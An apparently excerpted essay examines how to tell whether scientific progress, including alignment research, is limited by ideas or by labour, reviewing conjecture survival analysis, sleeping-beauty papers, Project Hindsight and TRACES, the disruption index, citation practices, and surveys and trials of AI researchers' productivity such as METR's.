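Calendar time is a poor measure of difficulty when the number of people looking varies. Suppose 2 people take ten years to make one discovery, and 100 people take one year to make another. The first took 20 researcher-years and the second took 100, so the first was easier despite the longer delay.

This correction assumes that 100 people do 100 times as much useful work as one person. They will do less if they duplicate one another's work or if some of the thinking has to happen in sequence. Suppose that useful effort grows only with the square root of the number of people. Then the discovery with two people looking took 10 × √2, or about 14 units of effort, and the one with a hundred took 1 × √100, or 10, so the discovery with the longer delay was the harder one after all. Whether researchers "stack", which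 Nate Soares doubts in the case of alignment, therefore affects how we should interpret past delays and plan future research.

Some mathematical problems apparently stayed unsolved because no suitable expert had spent a few months on them. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao said that AI models are good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, work that people find tedious and thankless. His colleague Javier Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in their November 2025 paper with a few months' work. With AI, the team got comparable results in a day or two, in many fields where they were not experts.

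### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Any list of discovery lags leaves out the discoveries that nobody has made yet, and these may have the longest lags. On a list compiled in 2026, an invention that became feasible in 2000 can have a lag of at most 26 years, while one that became feasible in 1500 can have a lag of five centuries. The longest lags will therefore seem to shrink over time even if people get no better at inventing. The same problem affects the conclusion in Marginal Revolution that most useful technologies arrive soon after they become possible, because a survey of inventions can include only those that have arrived.

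Mathematics offers a partial solution because mathematicians publish conjectures, which are statements they suspect are true but can't yet prove. The conjectures that are still open give us a list of what is missing. We can account for them with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

Suppose mathematicians prove three of five conjectures, after 5, 10 and 20 years, and the other two are still open after 50 and 8 years. The average wait for the three proofs was about 12 years. But the five conjectures were open for a total of 93 years, or 31 years per proof. If the chance of a proof is the same each year, 31 years is the better estimate of the average wait.

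The Kaplan–Meier method does not assume that the chance of a proof stays constant. Each time someone proves a conjecture, the method multiplies the estimated share still open by the fraction of conjectures under observation that are still unproved. The proof at 5 years leaves four out of five, or 80%. The recent conjecture drops out before 10 years, because nobody knows yet whether it will stay open that long. The proof at 10 years therefore leaves two out of three, which lowers the share to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. The proof at 20 years leaves one out of two, which lowers it to 27%.

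AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applies this method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimates that half remain open after about 100 years. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 84 were open. They could not rule out a constant 1% chance of a proof each year, which would leave half of them open after 69 years. Both estimates are probably too long for conjectures in general, because conjectures proved quickly seldom become famous.

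Hisano and Sornette also warn that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true pattern. If the number grows by about 2% a year, the fifty years after 1950 contain 2.7 times as much mathematical labour as the fifty years before. They nevertheless estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, by 2024. Their figure seems to be the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when the problem was posed, but they made the estimate in 2012, when it was still unsolved. If the chance of a solution was 1% each year, the chance for the remaining 12 years was about 11%. The problem was still open in December 2026.

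Survival analysis doesn't help much with inventions like the bicycle. Before Drais, nobody had listed "a vehicle with two wheels in a line" as an unsolved problem, so it couldn't be counted as open. An idea is most clearly missing when people don't know what they are missing, but such cases enter the data only after somebody has had the idea.

### Ideas that were already in print

Sometimes a field seems to lack an idea only because nobody has noticed the right paper. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) gave that name to papers that hardly anyone cites for years and then suddenly attract a lot of attention. He searched about 20 million articles from 1980 onwards. Of the million or so from 1988, only 48 had ten or fewer citations in their first ten years and then more than 20 in the next four.

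His most extreme example was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between particles. Nobody else cited it for ten years. Joseph Polchinski then rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague remembered the paper. Like Mendel, Romans was recognized after others had rediscovered his idea, so his paper may have done little to make the advance happen sooner.

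van Raan had to choose how few citations counted as sleep and how many as waking up. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided such thresholds and measured 22 million papers from more than a century. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and added up how far it fell below the line in between. Their "beauty coefficient" is

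B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where cₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, ℓₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper with no citations until year 10, when it gets 20, scores 90. One whose citations rise steadily to 20 scores 0.

The scores formed a continuous range, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues also found that about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This suggests that one field may lack an idea that another already has.

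Late citations could be due to chance, as Burrell (2005) argued in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, so they don't always mean that an idea was ahead of its time. But simple models of chance do not seem to produce the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper scored above 30, whereas one real paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

But scientists may also use an idea for decades without citing its source. According to the formula, citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with many variables, took off in 2002, long after the method had become standard. In other cases, a known method may have lacked a use. Citations to a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide took off in 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene, which chemists can make from graphite oxide.

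Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation database, spent two decades collecting examples of delayed recognition and then came to think it was largely a myth. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) recounts that he and Wolfgang Glänzel examined about half a million papers and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. This is compatible with a continuous range of scores, because high scores can still be rare. Van Raan estimated that even the milder cases number only 100 to 1,000 a year, out of about a million papers. However, none of these counts includes papers that have yet to be recognized.

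AI systems have begun to find published solutions that people had overlooked. Much of the early help that language models gave with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős was a kind of literature search, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. In at least two cases, though, a model found an original proof with little human input. If a solution was already in the literature, the years that the problem spent on a list of open questions are evidence of how little people had read rather than how hard the idea was to have.

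## What do a result's ancestors and citations show?

Another way to explain an advance is to trace the earlier work it built on and see what kind of research that was. In the 1960s two US government agencies did this on a large scale and reached opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense found that research with no practical aim had contributed almost nothing directly to its recent weapons. The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund such research, found that research of this kind made up about 70% of the work behind five other innovations.

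### Two traces with opposite answers

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft. They looked for science or technology that an earlier system with roughly the same job had not used, then traced its origins through interviews and old files.

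The teams counted "events", defining an event as the appearance of a novel idea together with the work that first examined or tested it. One component might depend on a single event or on a long chain of them. The teams documented 710 events, which they thought was a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found. Chalmers Sherwin, the official in charge, reported that a recognized defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

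In response, the National Science Foundation commissioned a study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). It covered the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, a magnetic material used in early computer memory, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. Its events were earlier pieces of research that contributed to one of these innovations. The trace for the magnetic material, for example, begins in 1895 with work on the chemistry of crystals.

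| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor** | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| **Innovations** | 20 military systems, most of them successors to earlier ones | 5 new technologies |
| **What counted as an event** | A novel idea and the first work to test it | A piece of research that contributed |
| **Earliest events** | 1945 | 1850s |
| **Latest events** | During the system's development | When the innovation first appeared |
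| **Share from undirected research** | 0.3% | About 70% |

### Why the answers differ

Critics of Project Hindsight first attacked its time limit. Because the teams ignored everything before 1945, they looked back at most about 20 years, and often much less. Engineers started developing the Bullpup missile in 1954, so undirected research had only nine years to reach it for the study to count it. But the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself found that some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a military system, compared with about nine years for basic research on an assigned problem.

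The time limit can't explain the whole difference. In TRACES, about 30% of the undirected events happened in the last 20 years before the innovation. Out of every 100 events, 70 were undirected, so about 21 of those would fall within a 20-year limit. Even if all 30 of the other events did too, undirected research would still account for 21 out of 51, or 41%. With a ten-year limit, the same calculation gives at least 26%, still far above 0.3%.

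The choice of cases must also have mattered. Project Hindsight mostly compared new weapons with older ones and counted only what had changed, so physics that both generations relied on got no credit. This came closer to measuring what recent research had added than what the weapon needed to exist. TRACES studied new technologies and came closer to measuring what they needed to exist, but it stopped counting once the innovation appeared, so it left out later engineering. That could be a lot of work, since 60% of the events behind the Minuteman II missile happened after its development had begun.

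Neither agency chose its cases at random. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, explains that analysts give such studies limited credence because the choice of innovations tends to be arbitrary. People can pick cases that fit what they already expect of basic research, such as the electron microscope if they expect it to matter or a howitzer if they don't.

The two studies also defined undirected research differently. In Project Hindsight, it meant small, separate efforts that were not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission, so a physicist's curiosity-driven work inside a coordinated defence programme might count as directed. In TRACES, it meant research by people seeking knowledge without special regard for its use, and the team for each technology classified its own events. If a chemist made a new material with no product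 in mind, the work could count as undirected science in TRACES but as technology in Project Hindsight.

Both sponsors had an interest in the result. The Defense Department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. Its study found that this money had directly or indirectly supported about 95% of the new knowledge in its weapons, and the department concluded that it should keep asking for such funds. The National Science Foundation would have struggled to justify its budget if undirected research had really contributed only 0.3%. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in 1966 that a draft of the defence study had called the contribution of recent undirected research very small. After the foundation and the White House science office expressed concern, officials replaced this with a milder sentence saying that recent research had contributed most when it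 was "oriented".

The philosopher Karl Kreilkamp, who worked at the foundation, objected that Project Hindsight counted every event equally. The transistor counted as much as a modest improvement to a single missile. Weighting each event by the number of systems that used it would not change the answer much. Even if both undirected events had contributed to all 20 systems and every other event to only one, the undirected share would rise only to about 5%. The objection therefore depends on how much worse the weapons would have been without the transistor, which nobody measured.

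The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering hoped to calculate the return on each piece of research but made no significant progress. Part of the difficulty was that weapons improved largely because many innovations worked together, according to Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, an article in the journal *Science*. Dividing the credit among those innovations poses the same problem as Lewontin's bricks and mortar, but with hundreds of workers instead of two.

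### What the events leave out

Even if the two agencies had agreed on everything, their categories would not have separated ideas from effort. "Undirected" describes why people did the research, and research with or without a practical aim can involve a brilliant idea or ten years of routine measurements. Project Hindsight also counted each idea and the work of testing it as one event, which made it impossible to separate the two.

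Tracing backwards from successes also hides effort by leaving out failed attempts. A trace of the light bulb would include the filament that worked but not the hundreds that burned out. A material found on the first try and one found after a thousand tests would each appear as a single event. A long list of events might mean that an advance needed many ideas, or only that its history was easy to reconstruct.

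A less famous finding from Project Hindsight seems more useful for identifying ideas. Several important scientific contributions came from people who were not recognized experts at the time. In the cases the investigators examined, colleagues knew about the work and disagreed sharply about the approach's merit. The researcher then left the group and found new funding elsewhere. Giving the experts more money would probably have funded the wrong approach, which is some evidence that the idea was scarce. But the investigators looked only at dissenters who turned out to be right, so we don't know how many others left to pursue something that failed.

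### Basic research in medicine

The medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worried that officials would apply the lessons of weapons research to medicine. In 1976 they published a study of ten major advances in treating heart and lung diseases. With the help of experts, they selected 529 key articles and classified each one. They found that 41% of the articles reported work that was not clinically oriented at the time, and 62% reported basic research.

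These percentages imply that at least 21% of the articles were both basic and clinically oriented. Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if it looked for the mechanism behind an effect, even when the researchers had a particular disease in mind. Their 62% is therefore not comparable with the 0.3% for undirected science in Project Hindsight. Research on blood clotting done in order to treat strokes would count towards the first figure but probably not the second.

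Richard Smith, an editor at the *British Medical Journal*, reassessed the study in 1987, called it unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. In *From Bedside to Bench* (2003), Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies, and concluded that the original study, as published, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then developed a different method, in which they surveyed experts to choose five advances and used publication databases to find the research behind them. By this method, only 2% to 21% of the research was basic.

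Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into the new percentages, since their method also has serious limitations. Newborn care may also depend less on basic research than heart surgery does. The failed replication is more informative than the gap between 62% and 21%, because if a second team can't follow the same steps to a list of key articles, the result depends partly on which experts chose the articles.

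### Tracing forwards

Researchers can avoid picking successes in advance by starting with a body of old research and tracing the later work that cites it. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* (2020) starts with 18,197 articles from the early 1980s that acknowledged support from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a US funder of basic biology. About 760,000 later articles cited at least one of them, and about 8.4 million cited at least one of those. Patents that cited at least one article in this network protected 774 drugs, or 72% of the approved drugs for which the researchers had patent information.

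This is weaker evidence for the value of the original research than it sounds. The network contains about nine million articles, so it would be surprising if most drugs were *not* connected to it. Another funder's articles from the same years might well lead to most of the same drugs. The study has no such comparison, and it acknowledges that nobody knows how much credit should pass through several generations of citations. Showing counterfactual impact would require evidence that some of the drugs would have arrived later, or not at all, without the research.

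### Measuring whether a paper displaced its predecessors

Some citation measures use the pattern of links as well as their number. The best known is the disruption index, which rests on a simple assumption about how people cite. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing them. If it merely extends its predecessors, later authors should cite them together. The index is

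D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ),

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. A score of 1 means that everyone cites the paper and ignores its sources. A score of −1 means that everyone who cites either one cites both.

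Suppose six later papers cite a new paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and one of its references, and four cite only the references. The score is (6 − 2) / 12, or 0.33. Suppose also that one of the references is a popular statistics textbook, which another 84 papers cite for unrelated reasons. The score falls to 4 / 96, or 0.04, although the citations to the new paper haven't changed.

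Missing data can distort the score even more. If the database has no record of the paper's references, all eight papers that cite it appear to cite none of its sources, and the others drop out of the calculation. The score is then 8 / 8, or 1, the highest possible. Kim and colleagues found with simultaneous discoveries that a single reference can also change the score enormously.

### Small teams and declining disruption

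In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. Smaller teams had more disruptive results on average. As team size rose from 1 to 50 people, papers fell by about 70 percentiles in disruptiveness. Most of the difference remained when the researchers compared the same people working in teams of different sizes, so differences between the scientists who work in small and large teams don't explain most of it.

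People often choose the size of a team to suit the project, so this does not by itself show that ideas come from small groups or that adding labour gets in the way. A physicist who wants to test an established theory with a particle accelerator needs hundreds of colleagues, while one developing a new theory may be able to work alone. If the project determines the size of the team, splitting the accelerator team into groups of three would not produce new theories, and it would leave them unable to run the test.

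The relationship between team size and disruption may also be weaker than it first appeared. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts in scholarly citation practice*, note that reference lists have grown longer. The more references a paper has, the more chances later authors have to cite one of them, which tends to lower the paper's disruption score. After adjusting for this and other influences, Petersen and colleagues found a very small negative relationship, which became positive for teams of eight or more.

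Longer reference lists also matter for the index's most famous result. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they studied. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell because the number of other papers grew.

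Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, argued that the fall came mostly from missing data. Many old papers in the database had no recorded references and therefore scored exactly 1, as in the example above. When Holst and colleagues checked the original documents, they found that most did contain references. As record-keeping improved, papers without recorded references became a smaller share of the database and the average score fell. A plotting error had left these papers out of the published graphs of the scores, although they were still in the analysis. Holst and colleagues also found that randomly shuffling the citations produced much the same decline, as long as these papers were included.

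Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that disruption still fell by a statistically significant amount when they left those papers out. They also objected that the database their critics used had nearly three times as many papers without recorded references as their own. Both sides could be partly right, because the decline could be real but much smaller than 90%. With tens of millions of papers, even a tiny decline would be statistically significant. Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose slightly between 2005 and 2015 after their adjustments, so I would not treat even the direction of the recent trend as settled.

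### Does disruption mean ideas?

The index measures how later authors cited a paper, which is only loosely connected to what its own authors needed to write it. Park and colleagues give the example of James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which scores 0.62, and Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which made it practical to calculate how electrons behave in materials and scores −0.22. Both papers are famous for their ideas. The second scores lower because it built on a theorem that Kohn had published with another colleague a year earlier, and later authors kept citing the two papers together.

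A low score can also come from effort. Wu and colleagues give −0.58 to a 1995 experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted in the 1920s. The negative score fits this experiment, which confirmed an old idea after years of difficult laboratory work. But Kohn and Sham's paper also has a negative score, so we can't tell from the sign which kind of advance a paper made.

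High disruption scores are just as ambiguous. If a large team spends years measuring the positions of a billion stars, astronomers may stop citing the older catalogues, and the new one will look highly disruptive even if the team used only known methods. Watson and Crick's high score doesn't reflect the hard work other people did to produce the X-ray images they relied on.

The index may still help in choosing cases to investigate. If a paper displaced its predecessors, someone has to read it to find out whether the reason was a new idea, better data or a more efficient way of doing the same thing.

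### Why people cite

All of these measures treat a citation as a sign of influence, and often it isn't. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 citations in their own papers. The researchers said that 54% of the cited works had influenced them little or not at all. Some citations are courtesies to a colleague or a likely reviewer, and others just show that the author knows the field. Citation counts still carry some information, because highly cited papers were two to three times as likely as others to have had a substantial influence. But any single link in a chain of citations is more likely than not to reflect little or no influence.

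Credit also tends to go to the best-known version of an idea. Authors who cite a source for backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, usually choose a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa had published the core of the algorithm in 1970, but the 1986 paper does not cite him. Someone tracing references back from a modern language model would probably stop at the 1986 paper and date the idea 16 years too late.

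The most successful ideas may get hardly any citations, as happened for decades with Pearson's principal component analysis. Project Hindsight had the same problem, because its events did not include what the engineers had learned as students. Sherwin thought that undirected science mostly entered technology as established theory or through textbooks, handbooks and university courses. He did not dispute the value of such science over 50 years or more. Counting citations and tracing a result's ancestors are therefore both worst at detecting the ideas that everyone in a field has absorbed.

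### Alignment work that the databases miss

Citation databases were built mainly for journal and conference papers, but alignment researchers publish much of their work elsewhere. Richard Ngo's argument about insights, for example, is a forum post. AI companies often publish research on their own websites, and much of the rest appears as preprints, which some databases cover poorly.

In a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who writes as "nostalgebraist" described the "logit lens", a way of reading off what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. Many later papers on how language models work have used the technique and cited the post. A database without an entry for the post can't give it a score or show what it was based on.

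Gaps like this also distort the scores of papers that the database does include. Suppose a conference paper develops an idea from a forum post, which is its only reference, and ten later papers cite both. With complete records, the conference paper scores −1, because all ten cite it together with its source. If the post is missing from the database, the conference paper scores +1. Holst and colleagues found the same error in old papers. Here it would make alignment research look more original than it was. It would also give the credit to whoever turned the idea into a formal paper, even though that work may have been mostly experiments.

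Tracing the history by hand would avoid some of these problems. Forum posts have dates, and the comments below them often show who suggested what. Project Hindsight took roughly 40 person-years to document its 710 events, or about three weeks each, which would be feasible for a few dozen alignment results. But it found that ideas spread largely through personal contact. Conversations inside an AI company and most failed experiments leave no public record, so the historian would have to ask the researchers.

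## How far can researchers' own accounts be trusted?

Researchers remember failed experiments and chance conversations that aren't in any archive, and a survey takes far less work than reconstructing hundreds of events by hand. But to judge how much an input contributed to an advance, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, which nobody has seen.

In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1991) asked research executives at 76 major American firms about the new products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. He asked what share the firm could not have developed without a delay of a year or more if there had been no academic research in the 15 years before each one appeared. He drew the firms at random from seven manufacturing industries, and they accounted for about a third of those industries' sales.

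The average across the industries was 11% of products and 9% of processes. For products, the figure ranged from 1% in oil to 27% in drugs. Firms said that academic research had given very substantial help with a further 8% of products, meaning that they could have developed these without it, but only with much more money and time. It isn't clear how a much slower project differs from a substantially delayed one, and Mansfield thought that many of these products belonged with the first group for practical purposes. The true figure for products could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 19%.

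An earlier study of 121 innovations in the same industries attributed only about 7% of them to universities, because it counted only inventions conceived at a university. Mansfield also counted research that a firm needed but that did not contain the invention, such as the studies of silicon chemistry that preceded industrial silicones. In *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, a memorandum for the US Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1993) calls this broader definition very subjective and suggests that slightly different wording might have brought the results much closer to the earlier ones. Webre still thinks Mansfield's definition is closer to how the economy works.

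The firms also estimated that without the academic research, these products and processes would have arrived at least nine years later on average. Mansfield attributes the delay mostly to incentives, rather than to how hard the ideas were to find. Companies had little reason to do the research themselves, because it often seemed useless to them or they had no way to keep the benefits. If governments had closed the universities and paid companies to do the same work, the delay might have been much shorter.

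Mansfield used the survey to calculate that academic research earned society a return of about 28% a year. He warned that this was the return on the whole investment, not on an extra dollar. According to Webre, the Bush administration nevertheless used the estimate to help justify a $1 billion increase in funding for basic research. The increase may have been a good idea, but the survey could not show that, because academic research could be indispensable and the next dollar could still add little, as with the second peasant in Shapley's cornfield.

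Mansfield later repeated the survey with 77 firms for the years 1986 to 1994, and AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation* reports that the share was again above 10%. This makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of sampling, but the executives could have made the same mistake both times.

### One group, several answers

AI researchers have answered similar questions about their own field. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of whom worked in universities. The survey was designed to find out whether a shortage of computing was really what held AI research back. Which input came first in their answers depended on the question asked.

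| Question, in short | Input that came first |
|---|---|
| What was very or extremely important to your most significant project? | Talent (90%) |
| What would you spend a doubled budget on first? | Hiring (52%) |
| What most often made you revise a project? | Lack of data |
| What drove progress in AI over the past decade? | Computing (59% strongly agreed) |
| What will drive it over the next decade? | Better algorithms (53% strongly agreed) |

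Some of this comes from the survey's wording. Respondents rated how important "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" and "large amounts of compute" were to their most significant project, and only 52% called the latter very or extremely important. Every project needs some skill, but a project can depend on computing without needing a large amount of it. "Talent" also covers both ideas and effort, because a talented colleague may supply the missing idea or just get through the experiments faster. We therefore can't tell from the 90% figure whether ideas or effort was important.

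The question about a doubled budget is more useful to a funder, because respondents had to choose. About a fifth would have bought computing first, and a similar share would have collected or cleaned data. But the 52% for hiring combines two options, hiring researchers and hiring programmers and engineers. The answer also depends on budget size, since doubling a small university grant might pay for a student but not for a cluster of expensive chips.

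Respondents were also asked to judge both their own project and the whole field, and the best answer for one may be wrong for the other. People tend to credit whatever varies, and the price of computing varied far more over the decade than between teams.

Projects also differ in how much they contribute to the field. Gelles and colleagues found that researchers who used the most computing were the most worried about not having enough. Suppose that in a hypothetical field of 100 projects, 10 need vast amounts of computing and produce most of the progress. All 100 teams could truthfully say that computing mattered most to the field, even though the other 90 could also truthfully say that talent mattered most to their own projects. Researchers may also be biased, crediting their own successes to skill and other people's to expensive equipment.

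The change between the past and the next decade is harder to interpret, because the survey results fit two explanations. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that computing was a driver of progress fell from 59% for the past decade to 40% for the next, while the share for better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%. Respondents may have expected computing to become harder to scale up, in which case the two answers are consistent. Or they may have undervalued the past decade's algorithms because these had become familiar and seemed obvious, which can't yet be true of future algorithms.

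These percentages measure how many people agree, not how much of the progress each factor caused. If 59% of people strongly agree that computing drove progress, computing could still be responsible for a tenth of the progress or nearly all of it.

### Imagining half as much

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, although each question went to only some of them. To gauge how much an input had contributed, they asked respondents to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of that input had been available. The inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

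On average, respondents thought there would have been the least progress if the cost of computing had fallen half as much, and the most if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved instead. But they disagreed widely about every input, and the averages were close enough that Grace and colleagues took them as evidence against the common view that cheap computing was the dominant cause of progress.

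The comparison is also not quite fair, because "half" meant something different for computing. To match earlier surveys, the question described computing costs falling about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price of computing really fell a hundredfold, half of that on a logarithmic scale would be a tenfold fall, and the same money would have bought a tenth as much computing at the end of the period. Respondents who worked this out were comparing a 90% loss of computing with a 50% loss of another input. That alone might explain why computing came first.

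The inputs also overlap, because funding pays for researchers and computers, and researchers produce the algorithms. Someone who imagines half the funding has to decide whether there would also be fewer researchers, so two people who agree completely about how AI progresses could give very different answers.

Grace and colleagues received more answers of 0% or 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. An answer of 0% meant that halving the input would have made no difference, and 100% meant that it would have wiped out all progress. Someone who answered 100% for computing may have been imagining no computing at all rather than half as much, while someone who answered 0% may have assumed that something else would have made up for the loss. If a fifth of respondents answer 100% and the rest average 40%, the overall average rises to 52%, so a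 minority who misread the question can easily change the ranking. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still rank computing first but no longer say which inputs came last.

The ranking resembles the one that Gelles and colleagues found for the past decade, in which computing also came first and better algorithms and more researchers came last. This similarity supports the ranking, since the two surveys used quite different wording. But they drew on overlapping groups of researchers, who may all have absorbed the same popular account of why AI improved.

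Another result from the 2023 survey shows how much wording can affect even experts' answers. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. Doing all tasks may differ somewhat from doing all jobs, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

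### Checking the reports against measurements

Nobody can rerun the past decade with half as many researchers, so these estimates can't be checked against a known answer. But researchers can test whether people are good at an easier task, judging how much a tool has just helped them with their own work.

Between February and June 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed tasks they already intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, but METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers were off by 22 percentage points and mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

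This result is now useless as a guide to what AI does for programmers, because the tools have improved so much. By November 2026 METR was attributing most of a recent speed-up at the AI company Anthropic to AI's help with research. But the trial is still just as relevant as evidence about self-reports. The developers were experts, and they only had to estimate time on tasks they had recently finished. Someone estimating what a whole field would have done with half its funding has a much harder job and gets no feedback. The trial was small, and people may misjudge a new tool more than a familiar input such as an extra colleague. Still, it should make us doubt that experience is enough to make these estimates accurate. The developers' errors were mostly in the same direction, so we should also doubt that errors will cancel out in a large sample.

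METR tried to update the measurement in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but concluded that the new results were unreliable. Time fell by 18% among developers from the first trial and by 4% among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they did something else while an AI agent was working.

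A trial can miss most of an effect if participants hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, or 22 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. METR thinks its estimates were probably too low for this reason. So measurement can fail too, in this case because developers had come to value AI too much to give it up. Alignment researchers might be just as reluctant to join a trial that could take away their computing or their best colleague.

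### Doing more and achieving more

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the *value* of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. To illustrate the difference, METR describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the gain in speed is large, but the researcher might not have bothered without AI, and the dashboard hardly improves the project.

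Whether a survey measures researchers' speed or the value of their work can change the conclusion about what alignment research is short of. If a researcher can run ten times as many experiments but none brings a solution closer, a survey about speed will suggest that labour was the constraint, and a survey about value may not.

But people find value harder to judge. METR worded two of its questions so that the answers should agree. Someone who said they would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced about half the value in one month without AI. The answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

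When respondents looked back to March 2025, their median estimate was that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3. That month fell in the middle of the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different people and AI could have raised the value of some people's work without saving time. But they are a reason not to treat remembered gains as measurements.

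METR's employees reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that its employees had corrected for the overestimate in its first trial, which would mean that warning people about a bias can reduce it. The employees may also have overcorrected, or AI may have helped less with their work. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while a far higher share of its staff and their contacts did.

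AI companies use surveys like this to judge whether their models could take over research. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of staff about using Claude models to assess this. METR reviewed that part of the report and criticised the number of respondents, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR notes elsewhere that Anthropic's published surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and in a group that small one person is more than 5% of the total. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

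### What to ask alignment researchers

A survey question about what limits research should name an advance, an input, an amount and a period, as in "If your team had had two more experienced researchers from January, and the same computing, when would you have finished?" A second version could replace the researchers with computing of the same cost. "Is alignment short of ideas or of labour?" is too vague, because respondents could be thinking of what is necessary, what is scarce or what would help most if there were more of it, in one project or in the whole field. The survey should give different wordings to randomly chosen groups, as Grace and colleagues did with their forecasts. If the ranking of the inputs changes with the wording, nobody should use it to decide what to fund.

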